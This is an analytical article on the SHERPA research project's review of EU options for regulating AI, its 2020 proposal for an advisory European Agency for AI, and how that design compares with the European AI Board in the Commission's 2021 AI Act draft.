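# The SHERPA project's review of AI regulation options and its proposal for a European Agency for AI

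## The SHERPA project and its review of regulatory options, 2018–2020

SHERPA was an EU-funded research project on the ethics and human rights of artificial intelligence and big data. Its full title was "Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems – a European perspective". The project used the term "smart information systems" (SIS) for systems that combine AI with big data analytics. In 2019 and 2020 it reviewed how the EU could regulate these systems, and in October 2020 it worked out in detail one option, an independent European Agency for AI. The EU never set up that agency. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, divides the work among national authorities, a board of member state representatives and an office inside the European Commission.

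The project began in May 2018 with a grant from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. Its eleven partners, in six countries, included De Montfort University in Leicester, which coordinated the work, the Finnish security company F-Secure and the Dutch standards institute NEN. Trilateral Research, a research consultancy, led the work on regulation. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, SHERPA planned to illustrate the problems through case studies, scenarios and artworks. It would then look for solutions through interviews, a large online survey, a Delphi study (repeated rounds of questions to a panel of experts) and a standing board of stakeholders.

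### EU law-making and the debate before the review

SHERPA could only advise. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, then amend the proposal, and both must agree before it becomes law. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons.

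On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that asked for, among other things, an EU Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. An EU agency is a body with its own legal personality, management board and director, separate from the Commission. A roboticist had already welcomed the idea when the resolution was still a draft, in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*. The roboticist argued that commercial aircraft are safe because of tough certification and thorough accident investigation as well as good design, and that drones, driverless cars and care robots urgently needed safety standards too.

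The Commission saw no need for a new agency. It offered a high-level advisory body instead, according to *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022), in which SHERPA researchers later presented their own design. The advisory body became the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which could give the Commission expertise but had no authority over anyone who built or used AI. Some member states, including France, kept calling for an EU regulator. Most governments left AI to existing regulators, chiefly in finance and competition law, where oversight was well established.

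In February 2020 the Commission proposed its own structure in a White Paper, a document that sets out policy ideas for consultation before any draft law. The structure was a framework for cooperation between national competent authorities, the public bodies that each member state would designate to apply the rules. Through this network the authorities would exchange information and good practice, spot emerging trends, advise on standards and certification, and issue guidance and opinions. Stahl and colleagues compare the plan to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which national authorities enforce while coordinating through a European board. The Commission argued for acting at EU level because separate national rules would fragment the single market. This argument supports common rules but leaves open whether a network, an agency or the Commission itself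 should oversee them.

### How SHERPA carried out the review

The review had started before the White Paper appeared. In *A scoping paper*, which Trilateral Research prepared in 2019, SHERPA undertook to examine the advantages, risks and obstacles of each option, past successes and failures, and the roles of the people and organisations involved. It also wanted to know whether the options met the EU's standards for good law-making, and whether coercive or more flexible regulation would be better at building ethics and human rights into SIS.

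The researchers first listed options proposed by politicians, regulators, academics and civil society groups, and in earlier research, including SHERPA's own. They took their assessment criteria from templates for regulatory impact assessment, which governments use to examine a rule before adopting it, from the Commission's Better Regulation guidance, and from earlier research comparing regulatory alternatives for AI. In July 2019 they tried the criteria out on two options and revised them. They then invited outsiders to comment by 20 September, asking whether options or criteria were missing and whether any option was "already dead in the water".

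SHERPA published the resulting review as *D3.3 Report on regulatory options* (Rodrigues, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2020), where "D3.3" is the project's deliverable number. The report was dated December 2019 and posted in January 2020, a month before the White Paper, then revised several times up to February 2021. It counted as a regulatory option any proposed law, public body, or other tool or mechanism for governing AI, but left out well-established legislation. It therefore treated the GDPR as background and not as an option. This scope allowed the report to compare new ideas with one another, but made it less suited to finding out whether governments could get the same result by enforcing existing laws, which was the main argument of those who opposed a new regulator.

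### The kinds of option and their risks

SHERPA's policy brief on the review, *Moving forward on regulating AI and big data in Europe*, picked out five options and named a benefit for each. An EU task force would promote cooperation on legal questions and make the law clearer at EU level. Common EU definitions would bring consistency. Certification, in which an assessor confirms that a system meets a standard, would raise trust. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision, would shorten the time it takes for rules and technology to adjust to each other. Algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation examines in advance what a system will decide and whom it could harm, would make it easier to explain whether an automated decision was lawful, fair and legitimate.

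The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 shows how rules on impact assessments can go wrong. The bill would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition authority, require companies to assess their high-risk automated decision systems. According to Stahl and colleagues, critics objected that companies could keep the results to themselves and that the bill did too little to secure neutral assessors. The bill also let the FTC decide how often companies must repeat the assessments, which some commentators thought could become a heavy burden for software that changes all the time. A second 2019 bill, on deepfakes, raised the worry that people would stop making satirical videos of politicians for fear of breaking the law. These objections don't rule out either kind of regulation, but they show that much depends on drafting details that a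 short description of an option leaves out.

*Report of Interview Analysis* (Iordanou, Christodoulou and Antoniou, 2020) describes six interviews in which SHERPA researchers put the regulatory options and the idea of a new regulator to legal professionals and policy makers. One interviewee pointed out that image recognition and the automated analysis of legal texts are both AI but raise quite different problems for a legislator. A common definition of AI gives consistency by grouping such technologies together, but the more it covers, the less it helps a regulator decide what to check.

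### Three trends and a traffic light

From the literature of 2017 to 2019, SHERPA identified three trends:

- a widely recognised need for AI regulation, soft or hard, ideally above the national level;
- proposals for a new regulatory body, mainly with soft law powers, meaning that it would issue guidance, opinions and recommendations that do not legally bind anyone;
- calls to review existing law and then either revise it or add instruments made specifically for AI.

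The agreement on the need for regulation is limited, since "soft or hard" covers everything from a voluntary code to a statute with fines. SHERPA found that many proposals favoured stricter regulation, but also that there was clear disagreement. Companies accepted that some rules were necessary but did not agree on whether to write the rules themselves, share the task with public authorities or leave it to the state. The trend towards bodies with soft law powers mattered most for SHERPA's next step, the design of an agency, which its researchers also made mainly advisory.

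SHERPA sorted its recommendations for policy makers into three traffic-light categories. "Stop" marked activities that governments should end or help to end. "Watch" marked areas that needed careful steps, more research and monitoring, and "go" marked measures that governments could take at once to encourage beneficial and responsible AI. SHERPA's brief also recommended that legislators combine technical, legal and ethical instruments, and that they support especially secure systems where AI posed a likely and severe risk to people's rights, above all those of children, minorities and the elderly.

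The brief is cautious about legislation. In it, SHERPA told policy makers to take seriously the possibility that regulation would fail, and warned that hasty or badly made AI laws could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. SHERPA later asked the EU institutions for its preferred remedy, a strong legal standard at EU level. Supporting a binding law is compatible with worrying about a bad one, but the project's emphasis had moved from caution about legislation to support for it.

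### Seven proposed regulators

The part of the review most relevant to an EU agency covers proposals for new regulatory bodies. Stahl and colleagues summarise seven such proposals in an annex to their 2022 article. They took the assessments from D3.3 and from a report by SIENNA, another EU project on the ethics of new technologies, and added no new analysis. For each body, they record what it would regulate, what gap it would fill, and its pros and cons. They also record an assessment of whether it is feasible, sustainable and future-proof, meaning whether someone could set it up, keep it going and adapt it as technology and policy changed.

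| Proposed body | Proposer, year | Main drawbacks | Final assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Agency for Robotics and AI | European Parliament, 2017 | The Commission rejected it | Too little detail to judge |
| EU task force of sector regulators | SHERPA stakeholder board, 2019 | Limited capacity, risk of duplication | Depends on political will and on support from the member bodies |
| Network of national authorities | European Commission, 2020 | Possible burden on small firms | Feasible, sustainable and adaptable |
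| Digital Authority | UK House of Lords, 2019 | Cost, mission creep, overregulation | Details unclear; depends on funding and political independence |
| Online harms regulator | UK government, 2019 | Risks to free expression and privacy; covers AI only indirectly | Too loosely defined to judge |
| "FDA for algorithms" | Andrew Tutt, 2017 | Possible harm to innovation, lack of resources | Needs secure funding and deep expertise; exposed to policy changes |
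| FTC as robotics regulator | Woodrow Hartzog, 2015 | No power over banks or non-profits; cannot approve cars or medical devices | Feasible and sustainable; possibly future-proof |

The seven bodies would do different jobs. Tutt's regulator, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. The Digital Authority would watch for gaps in regulation, advise the UK Parliament and government, and help existing regulators, but it would have no enforcement powers. For the European Parliament's robotics agency, the annex highlights a public register of autonomous systems, which would make safety recalls as simple as they are for cars with identification numbers.

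The Commission's network and Hartzog's plan for the FTC did clearly better than the other proposals, and both rely largely on existing authorities. This is a reasonable result for a test of feasibility, because an existing regulator already has staff, a budget and a legal basis, while the promoters of a new body have to explain how it would get all three. Parliament's agency did badly because Parliament's resolution described it too briefly, so its result is little evidence of whether an agency would work.

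SHERPA's stakeholder board, about thirty people from industry, civil society, policy and research, suggested a task force in 2019 to bring together regulators that already oversee particular fields. It would address weak cooperation and coordination between these regulators, uneven application of EU law to AI and big data, and cross-border risks. The researchers expected it to clarify legal questions at EU level, give regulators a good setting for working together and help the EU take a common position on AI.

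They also gave a longer list of drawbacks. A task force is limited by its members' capacity. Without a clear mandate, it might repeat the work of existing EU agencies and frustrate stakeholders further. It would have to change the EU's regulatory culture, manage conflicts with limited resources, find money and cope with staff turnover. The final assessment concluded that its feasibility and sustainability would depend on support inside and outside the participating bodies, and on the political will to create and maintain it. The task force would also need to reassure those bodies, which have their own priorities, that taking part would not interfere with their main mission. Most of these difficulties arise because a task force borrows its people and authority from organisations that can take them back. An agency with its own budget and staff would avoid several of these problems, though it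 would cost more and could still duplicate the work of others.

### What the method can and cannot show

A qualitative review of this kind is good at finding what a proposal has left out. It identifies missing powers, unclear mandates and dependence on other bodies' goodwill, and someone designing an institution can use such a list directly. It is much less useful for choosing between proposals. None of the seven assessments estimates costs. Stahl and colleagues list the expense of a new body as a drawback of the Digital Authority but give no figure, and they neither weight the criteria nor rank the bodies by the harm they would prevent.

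Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023), a study for the UK government, defines a baseline and two hypothetical scenarios, one with a central AI regulator and one with changes to existing sector regulation. It also includes a logic model, which sets out how an intervention should lead to its effects. With a baseline, an analyst can ask how much a new regulator would add. SHERPA's format doesn't allow an analyst to answer that question because it describes each body on its own.

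The evidence behind the seven assessments is also uneven. The favourable verdict on the network of national authorities consists largely of quotations from the White Paper, in which the Commission argued for its own plan. The assessment relies on statements that the framework "should" support innovation or "must" leave room for further developments, in place of evidence that it would. One of the drawbacks listed for the "FDA for algorithms", that the FTC might not learn that an assessment was needed, seems to apply to the Algorithmic Accountability Act instead, since Tutt's regulator would examine algorithms itself before they reached the market. The table is therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask about each proposal than as a set of verdicts.

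SHERPA raised a more serious objection to the network itself in its response to the Commission's consultation. Its *Supplemental Feedback to the European Commission on its White Paper*, sent in June 2020, agreed that national authorities were a strength to build on, but argued that a network spanning so many kinds of expertise and national powers would need "a strong central node with legal competences and sufficient funding". The interviews gave some support to the point about funding. One interviewee quoted by Iordanou and colleagues warned against repeating the experience of the GDPR, which many supervisory authorities had lacked the funds and resources to apply properly. Most interviewees wanted an EU regulator for AI, while some thought existing law already covered the issues. There were only six interviews, so this majority is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

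The same reply went beyond the White Paper in other ways. The Commission had asked whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk uses of AI. SHERPA wanted lighter compulsory requirements for other uses too, because it doubted that the Commission's test for high risk would catch unforeseen harms. It also asked for a complaints procedure with powers to investigate and to stop the use of a technology. It had not finished designing the central node, but it told the Commission that it was already writing the terms of reference, which would set out the new body's purpose, functions and structure.

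## The proposal for a European Agency for AI, 2020

SHERPA published the terms of reference for a European Agency for AI ("the Agency") on 30 October 2020 in *D3.6 Feasibility of a new regulator and proposal for a European Agency* (Rodrigues, Santiago and colleagues, 2020). The report examined whether the EU or its member states needed a new regulator for AI and big data, and how it would fit in with existing bodies. It proposed the Agency as an independent EU body that would advise EU institutions and national authorities but could not make rules or fine anyone. Stahl and colleagues set out the reasoning and most of the design in their 2022 article.

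### Arguments for and against a new regulator

The main argument for a new regulator is that overseeing AI takes technical, legal and ethical expertise, and it could help to bring this together in one body. Stahl and colleagues add that a truly independent regulator could demand access to the technical details of algorithms. The state could then vouch for the systems that passed inspection, much as it might use a kite mark to show that a product is safe. They also doubt that existing law is adequate, and argue that rules for individual countries may not work unless they are part of a uniform approach above the national level.

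The Agency would have addressed some of these arguments better than others. It would have had a scientific committee, and its guidance could have made national decisions more consistent. But its proposed functions did not include a right to demand code or documents from companies. The argument about access to algorithms therefore supports a stronger body than the one SHERPA designed.

The most basic objection is that a new regulator may duplicate the work of others. A 2018 UK House of Lords report found that existing regulators could cover many of the challenges with the help of new rules. SHERPA wanted the Agency to complement sector regulators, and asked the Commission to carry out a full impact assessment to find the gaps and settle the Agency's remit. This is a sensible way to avoid overlap, but the assessment might find no gap large enough to justify an agency.

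Critics of new regulators also worry about mission creep, in which a body gradually takes on work beyond its original purpose. SHERPA's policy brief of November 2020, *A European Agency for AI*, called for a founding law with clear boundaries. Yet Stahl and colleagues wanted the Agency to be able to change its own functions to meet unforeseen needs. These aims conflict, although a body without binding powers can do less damage by overreaching.

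Another danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the body that oversees it. SHERPA's safeguards were guaranteed funding, a management board appointed by three EU institutions, and an advisory committee that included civil society groups as well as companies. These would have helped, but the design had no specific rule on conflicts of interest. The Agency would also have drawn outside experts from a European public-private partnership on AI, data and robotics. A company would probably have found it easier to influence the Agency through technical advice than through the board.

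Small firms could be concerned about the cost of compliance. SHERPA proposed that they be represented on the advisory committee and that the Agency promote regulatory sandboxes. The Agency could not impose requirements, so most costs would have come from the AI legislation it advised on. Common assessment criteria might have saved money for firms selling in several countries. SHERPA had no estimate of these costs or savings.

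The design did least to address false assurance, the risk that people trust an AI system simply because a regulator exists. Stahl and colleagues note that this risk grows when nobody can punish failures. The Agency could have monitored certification schemes and exposed weak ones, but it would have relied on other authorities to act. SHERPA, however, avoided conflicts over trade secrets and intellectual property by leaving out powers to obtain and publish companies' information.

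### How SHERPA drew up the terms of reference

Before SHERPA studied the case for a new regulator, its grant description on CORDIS already gave "terms of reference for a regulator" as an example of the regulatory options it would present. In June 2020 the project was writing those terms while still investigating whether a new regulator was feasible. Because it had named this output in its grant, SHERPA had little incentive to conclude that no regulator was needed, but its researchers did raise that possibility with the people they consulted.

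The SHERPA researchers began with a draft based on their own research and discussed it with the project's stakeholder board on 23 March 2020, meeting online because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Thirteen of the board's roughly thirty members attended. The researchers asked them whether the EU or its member states needed a new regulator, which existing policies mattered, and which other options would be best if the answer was no.

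A focus group of five experts followed on 26 June. Nine people had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, and their answers, which Stahl and colleagues reproduce in an annex, differed widely. One respondent called a new regulator undesirable because its target was too vague: the worry had been big data three years earlier, was now AI, and would soon have another name. Another wanted to place the regulator inside an existing EU institution. A third suggested giving it more decision-making power than the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy authorities. The answers also included calls for audits and inspections, and a warning that an EU regulator would need access to information from the companies it investigated and enough staff to handle a useful number of cases.

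The researchers then revised the draft, taking account of the Commission's White Paper, a draft report from the European Parliament, and the remits of existing bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies. In August and September they showed the new version to ten experts, including policy makers, legal advisers, a member of parliament, and people from industry and civil society. The stakeholder board, project partners, colleagues and other interested people gave a final round of comments.

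These groups were small and selected. Iordanou and colleagues report that project partners found interviewees through their own networks or by searching the web for experts with relevant profiles. Such people are well placed to find mistakes in a draft, but their answers cannot show how much experts, companies or governments supported an agency.

Some of the interviews that Iordanou and colleagues analysed fit the final design. One interviewee said that EU institutions sometimes struggled with technical points and might benefit from an authoritative group of advisers. Another, who doubted that a new regulator was necessary, wanted each country to have the final say. An advisory agency would satisfy both interviewees, but not the questionnaire respondents who wanted inspections. Stahl and colleagues do not explain why they decided against inspections.

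### The thirteen functions

Stahl and colleagues list thirteen functions as the minimum for the Agency. Several concern the law. The Agency would check whether EU legislation on AI still served its purpose and recommend amendments to Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It would also identify possible red lines, which nobody developing or using AI should cross because doing so would violate human rights or seriously harm society. The EU institutions would decide whether to turn these into prohibitions.

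The Agency would publish general guidance on legal concepts, set benchmarks for enforcement, and issue opinions or advisories to the authorities that apply the law. For example, a benchmark might describe the evidence an authority should request before approving a system. The Agency would also help EU bodies and national authorities meet their own ethical and human rights obligations when commissioning or using AI.

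As part of this work, the Agency would help keep the definition of AI up to date. Stahl and colleagues adopted the High-Level Expert Group's definition for their article but expected it to need periodic revision. Updating the definition would partly address the concern of the respondent who thought the target too vague, but it would still be difficult to write a founding law for a body whose subject keeps changing.

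To deal with urgent problems, the Agency would run a risk alert system that notified the competent authorities of direct or indirect risks to human life and health. This scope is narrow for an agency devoted to fundamental rights. A recruitment program that rejected older applicants would probably not trigger an alert, however many people it affected. The Agency would also help coordinate the mandates and actions of national authorities, organise training and public dialogue, and align its activities with other EU programmes.

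The Agency's most influential work might have been on assessment, because even an advisory body can have considerable power if assessors use its criteria to decide which systems pass. The Agency would develop common criteria for assessing risk and for conformity assessment, the check that a product or AI system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. These criteria would cover the certification of ethical and human rights requirements, and the Agency would monitor how certification schemes worked. In a separate recommendation, SHERPA asked the Commission for guidance on AI impact assessments, including how to measure impacts and determine the level of risk, and said that the Agency should ideally lead this work.

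The remaining functions were to promote regulatory sandboxes and to represent the EU's approach abroad. The Agency would work with the United Nations, the OECD and the G20, and take a larger part in coordinating international technical standards for AI.

Stahl and colleagues state that the Agency would have an advisory role and no authority to make rules. None of its thirteen functions covers fines, orders to companies or complaints from the public. SHERPA had asked for a complaints procedure in June but did not assign it to the Agency. The management board could adopt "Decisions" as well as opinions and guidelines, and in EU law a decision normally binds those to whom it is addressed. Stahl and colleagues probably meant internal decisions, since they call the Agency advisory.

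### How the Agency would be organised

SHERPA wanted the Agency to be more than a gathering of national regulators. The Agency's main parts were:

- a management board, which would control the work programme and budget, nominate the executive director and approve the Agency's opinions and guidance;
- an executive board, which would prepare those documents, with rapporteurs coordinating the drafting;
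- an executive director, who would manage the Agency from day to day and represent it legally;
- a secretariat for analysis, administration and meetings;
- a network of EU bodies and national competent authorities, with one authority in each member state acting as the Agency's main contact;
- standing committees for scientific and technical questions, for advice from stakeholders, and for conformity and risk assessment.

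The director could also set up temporary working groups on technical subjects that no committee covered.

Stahl and colleagues do not clearly divide responsibilities between the Agency's management board and its director. They give the board the final decision on opinions and recommendations, but also list adopting and publishing them among the director's tasks. If the two disagreed, it would be unclear whose view became the Agency's. The proposed network also included Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. They could supply useful information, but SHERPA had named law enforcement as one of the most worrying uses of AI. Stahl and colleagues do not explain how the Agency would keep such members from influencing advice about their own systems.

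### Who would control the management board

Under the published rule, Parliament and the Commission would appoint equal numbers of board members, and the Council would appoint the "same number as the other two plus one extra". Members would serve for four years, with a possible second term. The rule does not specify the size of the board, and its wording could mean that the Council appoints one more member than each of the other institutions or one more than both combined. The same sentence ends with all three appointing "in equal number", which cannot be right if the Council has an extra member.

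There is a further puzzle about the Commission, which would appoint members but also be "represented in the Board without the right to vote". Perhaps its appointees would be independent people with votes, and a Commission official would attend as well. Or perhaps its appointees would be its representatives, and so have no vote. Suppose that Parliament and the Commission each appoint two members:

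| Council's appointees | Do the Commission's appointees vote? | Total votes | Council appointees' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one more than each of the others) | Yes | 7 | 3, no majority |
| 3 (one more than each of the others) | No | 5 | 3, a majority |
| 5 (one more than both together) | Yes | 9 | 5, a majority |
| 5 (one more than both together) | No | 7 | 5, a majority |

The same pattern holds if Parliament and the Commission appoint more than two members each. On three of the four readings, people chosen by national governments could approve or block any opinion if they voted together. They might not vote together, because SHERPA wanted the Agency's managers to be independent. Still, whether governments or the EU institutions as a group have more control depends on the wording, so a founding law would have to specify which reading applies.

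Strong national influence would not be unusual. The European Environment Agency's management board has one member for each member country, two from the Commission and two designated by Parliament. But SHERPA's formula would be awkward to combine with a seat for every country. With 27 Council appointees, one for each EU state, the board would need 53 members if the Council had one more than the other two institutions together, and 79 if it had one more than each of them.

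### Funding, audit and review

The policy brief lists nine operating principles, including respect for human rights, independence, transparency, fairness and efficiency. Most are general enough to suit any public body. SHERPA was more specific about money and accountability. It wanted guaranteed funding, an annual report, an independent external auditor, and proper follow-up to findings from audits and the EU's anti-fraud office. It did not propose a budget or staff numbers. Guaranteed funding protects a regulator from political pressure only if it is enough to do the work, as an interviewee had warned about the GDPR.

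Every five years, Parliament would evaluate the Agency with the help of an independent external expert and publish the findings. It would assess the Agency's performance and whether its mandate or founding regulation needed to change. If Parliament concluded that the Agency was no longer justified, it could propose abolishing it after consulting stakeholders and the Agency. Under the EU's normal procedure, Parliament would have to ask the Commission to propose a repeal, and the Council would have to agree, so the Agency could survive a bad review.

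The review also offered no way to tell whether a regulator has achieved its purposes. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that this needs further research, as does the question of whether progress in ethics and human rights can be measured and traced to a particular body. Parliament could count the Agency's opinions and check its accounts, but would find it much harder to tell whether people were better protected.

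### An imagined risk alert

In an invented example, a hospital in Portugal finds that its software for sorting emergency patients often misses heart attacks in women. The hospital tells the national authority, which informs the Agency through the network. The risk is to life and health, so the alert system applies, and the Agency notifies authorities in other countries where hospitals may be using the same software.

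The executive board then asks the scientific and technical committee to examine the problem. A rapporteur coordinates a draft advisory recommending that hospitals suspend the software until the supplier corrects it. The management board adopts the advisory, and each national authority decides how to respond under its own powers. The Portuguese authority might suspend the software while another country's authority waits for more evidence.

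Here the Agency would add speed and shared expertise. Without the alert, a Finnish or Greek authority might learn of the fault only after patients there had been harmed. But the Agency could not stop sales or make the supplier hand over its test data. Stahl and colleagues set no deadlines and do not say who would decide whether a report was serious enough for an alert. Much of the benefit would be lost if every warning had to wait for the management board.

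### Promoting the proposal

SHERPA issued the policy brief on 12 November 2020, while the Commission was preparing its AI legislation. In it, SHERPA urged the EU institutions to include the Agency in the new law and to get it working as soon as possible, "even if on a provisional or pilot basis". SHERPA argued that growing EU investment in AI research and the rapid deployment of new systems, including some for dealing with Covid-19, created a need for guidance.

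The call for speed was hard to reconcile with the request for a full impact assessment. An agency with its own legal personality also can only be created by a legal act, so a pilot that started before that act was passed would probably have had to borrow staff and authority from existing bodies. It would have shared the main weakness of the 2019 task force idea.

The proposal also became one of the project's final recommendations. SHERPA's *European Agency for AI* repeated the thirteen functions and called for a body that would support existing regulators without duplicating their work and could adapt to changes in technology and public expectations. SHERPA also interviewed Karen Melchior, a Danish member of the European Parliament from the liberal Renew Europe group, about rules and enforcement mechanisms for AI and the recommendation for an independent agency. According to CORDIS, the wider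 campaign included webinars, newsletters and a final event shared with two other EU projects and co-hosted by the European Parliament's panel on science and technology.

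## The Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal and SHERPA's response

The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, on 21 April 2021, five months after SHERPA's brief on the Agency. The draft contained binding rules for companies and public authorities but did not propose an agency. National authorities would enforce the rules, and a new European Artificial Intelligence Board ("the Board") would advise the Commission.

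### The draft rules and SHERPA's demands

The draft sorted AI by level of risk. It would ban four practices and require high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to meet rules on matters like data quality, documentation and human oversight. Providers would have to carry out a conformity assessment before selling these systems, then monitor them in use and report serious incidents. A few other systems, including chatbots, would have to meet transparency rules, and the rest would be subject only to voluntary codes of conduct. Fines for the most serious breaches could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

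On its recommendations website, SHERPA called for much the same structure as the Commission's proposal, with a mandatory EU framework, enforcement both before and after systems reach the market, and prohibitions on some uses. It wanted enough detail for developers to understand their duties and for authorities to check compliance. Like the Commission, it also wanted to limit the cost to small firms.

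The two differed more on the details. SHERPA's examples of possible prohibitions were lethal autonomous weapons and mass biometric surveillance in cities. The draft did not cover military AI, and it banned biometric identification only when police used it in real time in public places, with exceptions. SHERPA also wanted a voluntary labelling or certification scheme. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), such a scheme could be too complex and costly for small firms, and people might confuse the label with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry.

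SHERPA also asked for complaint and redress mechanisms. The Commission considered making effective redress a requirement for AI systems but dropped the idea, expecting that better documentation would help people use the legal remedies they already had. It also decided against a separate impact assessment for fundamental rights, reasoning that data protection law would normally require a similar exercise.

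SHERPA and the Commission agreed only partly, even on checks before sale. Under the draft, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems would assess their own products, and only remote biometric identification would need an outside assessor. SHERPA called for enforcement before market entry but did not specify who should do the checking.

The Commission estimated that applying the full requirements to all AI would cost about €3 billion by 2025, compared with €100 million to €500 million for high-risk systems alone. These estimates did not settle how far the rules should reach, because SHERPA had asked in 2020 for lighter duties outside the high-risk category, which would have cost less than the full set.

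### The Board in the draft

Under draft Articles 56 to 58, the Board's members would be the heads of the national supervisory authorities, one for each member state, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Commission would chair the Board, call its meetings, prepare the agenda and provide administrative support. The Board could adopt its own rules of procedure by a simple majority, but only with the Commission's consent. SHERPA, by contrast, had wanted the Commission to be represented on the Agency's management board without a vote.

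The Board would have three main tasks:

- to collect and share expertise and good practice among member states;
- to help make administrative practices uniform, including the running of regulatory sandboxes;
- to issue opinions and recommendations on implementing the Act, for example on technical standards and on guidelines for setting fines.

It would do all this while "providing advice and assistance to the Commission", and it would have no power over companies.

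The Commission planned five full-time posts to support the Board. Stahl and colleagues describe these as the Board's staff, but Commission employees moved from other work would fill them. The budget also allowed for ten meetings a year, costing €200,000 in total. Each member state might need 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision, or 27 to 675 across the EU. Nearly all the capacity to enforce the Act would therefore be national, and how well the Act was enforced would depend on what each government was willing to fund.

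### Why the Commission chose a board

The impact assessment gives three reasons for creating a body at EU level. Without one, member states might interpret the Act differently and would have no forum to agree on a common approach. No existing EU body had the full range of expertise on both safety and fundamental rights across all sectors. Pooling expertise would also be cheaper than having every country build its own.

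These are good reasons to create an EU body, but not to choose a board over an agency. The second and third arguably favour an agency, which could employ its own specialists. In its summary of the choices it had rejected, the Commission listed only one alternative to national authorities with a European board: "No cooperation at EU level". It did not compare the Board with an agency there, although Parliament had asked for an agency in 2017 and SHERPA had published a detailed design for one. The assessment is therefore evidence that some coordination was better than none, but it does little to explain why the Commission chose a board instead of an agency.

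The choice is harder to understand because the Commission, in a footnote, described the Board as an independent EU body with a status similar to that of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the GDPR, the EDPB has legal personality and elects its own chair, and the Commission attends without a vote. The draft Act, which the Commission published the same day as the assessment, gave the Board none of these protections.

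Under the E-commerce Directive of 2000, national authorities often failed to respond to each other's requests, partly because they had no clear deadlines, and came to distrust one another. The Commission concluded from this that the AI Act needed a specific system of cooperation, and its draft set time limits for handling dangerous AI systems that crossed borders.

### Comparing the Board with the Agency

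Stahl and colleagues compared the Agency's thirteen functions with the Board's tasks in Article 58. They judged that six fell within those tasks, two partly did, and three could. They found no counterpart for the other two, which were setting benchmarks for enforcement and running a risk alert system.

Several of these matches depend on a generous reading of the draft, while the two gaps are smaller than they look:

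| Agency function | Match found by Stahl and colleagues | Match on a closer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changes to legislation | Yes | Partial: the Board would advise the Commission, with no mandate to address Parliament or the Council |
| Develop criteria for risk and conformity assessment | Possible | Partial: the Board could comment on technical standards but not write them |
| Coordinate with other EU programmes | Yes | Weak: the provision concerns administrative practices in member states |
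| Promote the EU's approach abroad | Possible | None: the same provision has nothing to do with diplomacy |
| Set benchmarks for enforcement | None | Partial: the Board could help prepare guidelines on fines |
| Run a risk alert system | None | None for the Board, but national authorities and the Commission would exchange warnings |

The comparison also covers mainly Article 58, although other articles gave the Board a role. Article 84 would require the Commission to take the Board's views into account when reviewing the Act. This is a better basis for advice on legislation than anything in Article 58, though the advice would still go to the Commission.

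The draft's system of warnings was in some ways stronger than SHERPA's. Providers of high-risk systems would have to report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them. They would also have to report malfunctions that breached EU law on fundamental rights. If an authority found that a system broke the rules, it could order the provider to correct or withdraw it. If the problem extended beyond its own country, the authority would inform the Commission and the other member states. If the provider failed to act, the authority could restrict the system. Other states would then have three months to object, and the Commission would settle any dispute within nine months of the original notice.

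The draft's reporting duties would also have covered unlawful discrimination by a recruitment program, which the Agency's alerts would probably have missed. But an authority would normally warn other countries only after evaluating the system, whereas an alert service could pass on a credible suspicion sooner. The draft gave the Board no defined role in these warnings, so no expert body was responsible for looking for patterns across countries.

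National authorities would also have full access to the data that a provider used to train and test a system, and could demand the system's source code where they needed it to check compliance. SHERPA had not given the Agency this power. The Commission thus addressed one of the main arguments for a new regulator without creating one at EU level.

### Why the red lines moved into the law

SHERPA had left red lines for the Agency to identify later, but the Commission put its own list straight into the draft Act. The four banned practices were:

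- subliminal manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people in ways likely to cause such harm;
- social scoring by public authorities that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context;
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

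Stahl and colleagues therefore concluded that the Board would not be responsible for identifying red lines. It makes sense for elected legislators to decide on bans, because bans restrict what companies may sell and how the police may work, and an advisory body cannot impose them.

Under the draft, the Commission would review the list of high-risk uses every year and could add to it without a new law. Only Parliament and the Council could extend the bans, on a proposal from the Commission. The draft also provided for a general review of the Act three years after it began to apply and every four years after that. An independent body responsible for proposing new bans could have raised problems earlier.

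In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued that the first list's bans on manipulation might have little practical effect. The bans applied only where a system was likely to harm an individual, so they could miss harm that builds up gradually without a single serious event. A vendor could also avoid them by selling a general-purpose system for customers to configure, since few vendors would admit to a manipulative purpose.

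### SHERPA's four recommendations

Stahl and colleagues made four recommendations for improving the Board as legislators revised the draft. They did not ask the EU to replace the Board with their Agency.

The first recommendation was to make the Board more independent of the Commission, so that it could also serve Parliament and the Council. The second was to give more EU bodies permanent seats and set up standing committees on subjects such as ethics, technology and human rights. The two are connected, because experts who attend only when the chair invites them have little influence over what the Board discusses.

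The third recommendation was to widen the Board's tasks, for example to include general guidance on legal concepts for EU institutions, member states, companies and the public. But SHERPA had already placed general guidance within Article 58 in its own comparison. It did not specifically ask for the two functions it had found missing, which would have been the obvious additions.

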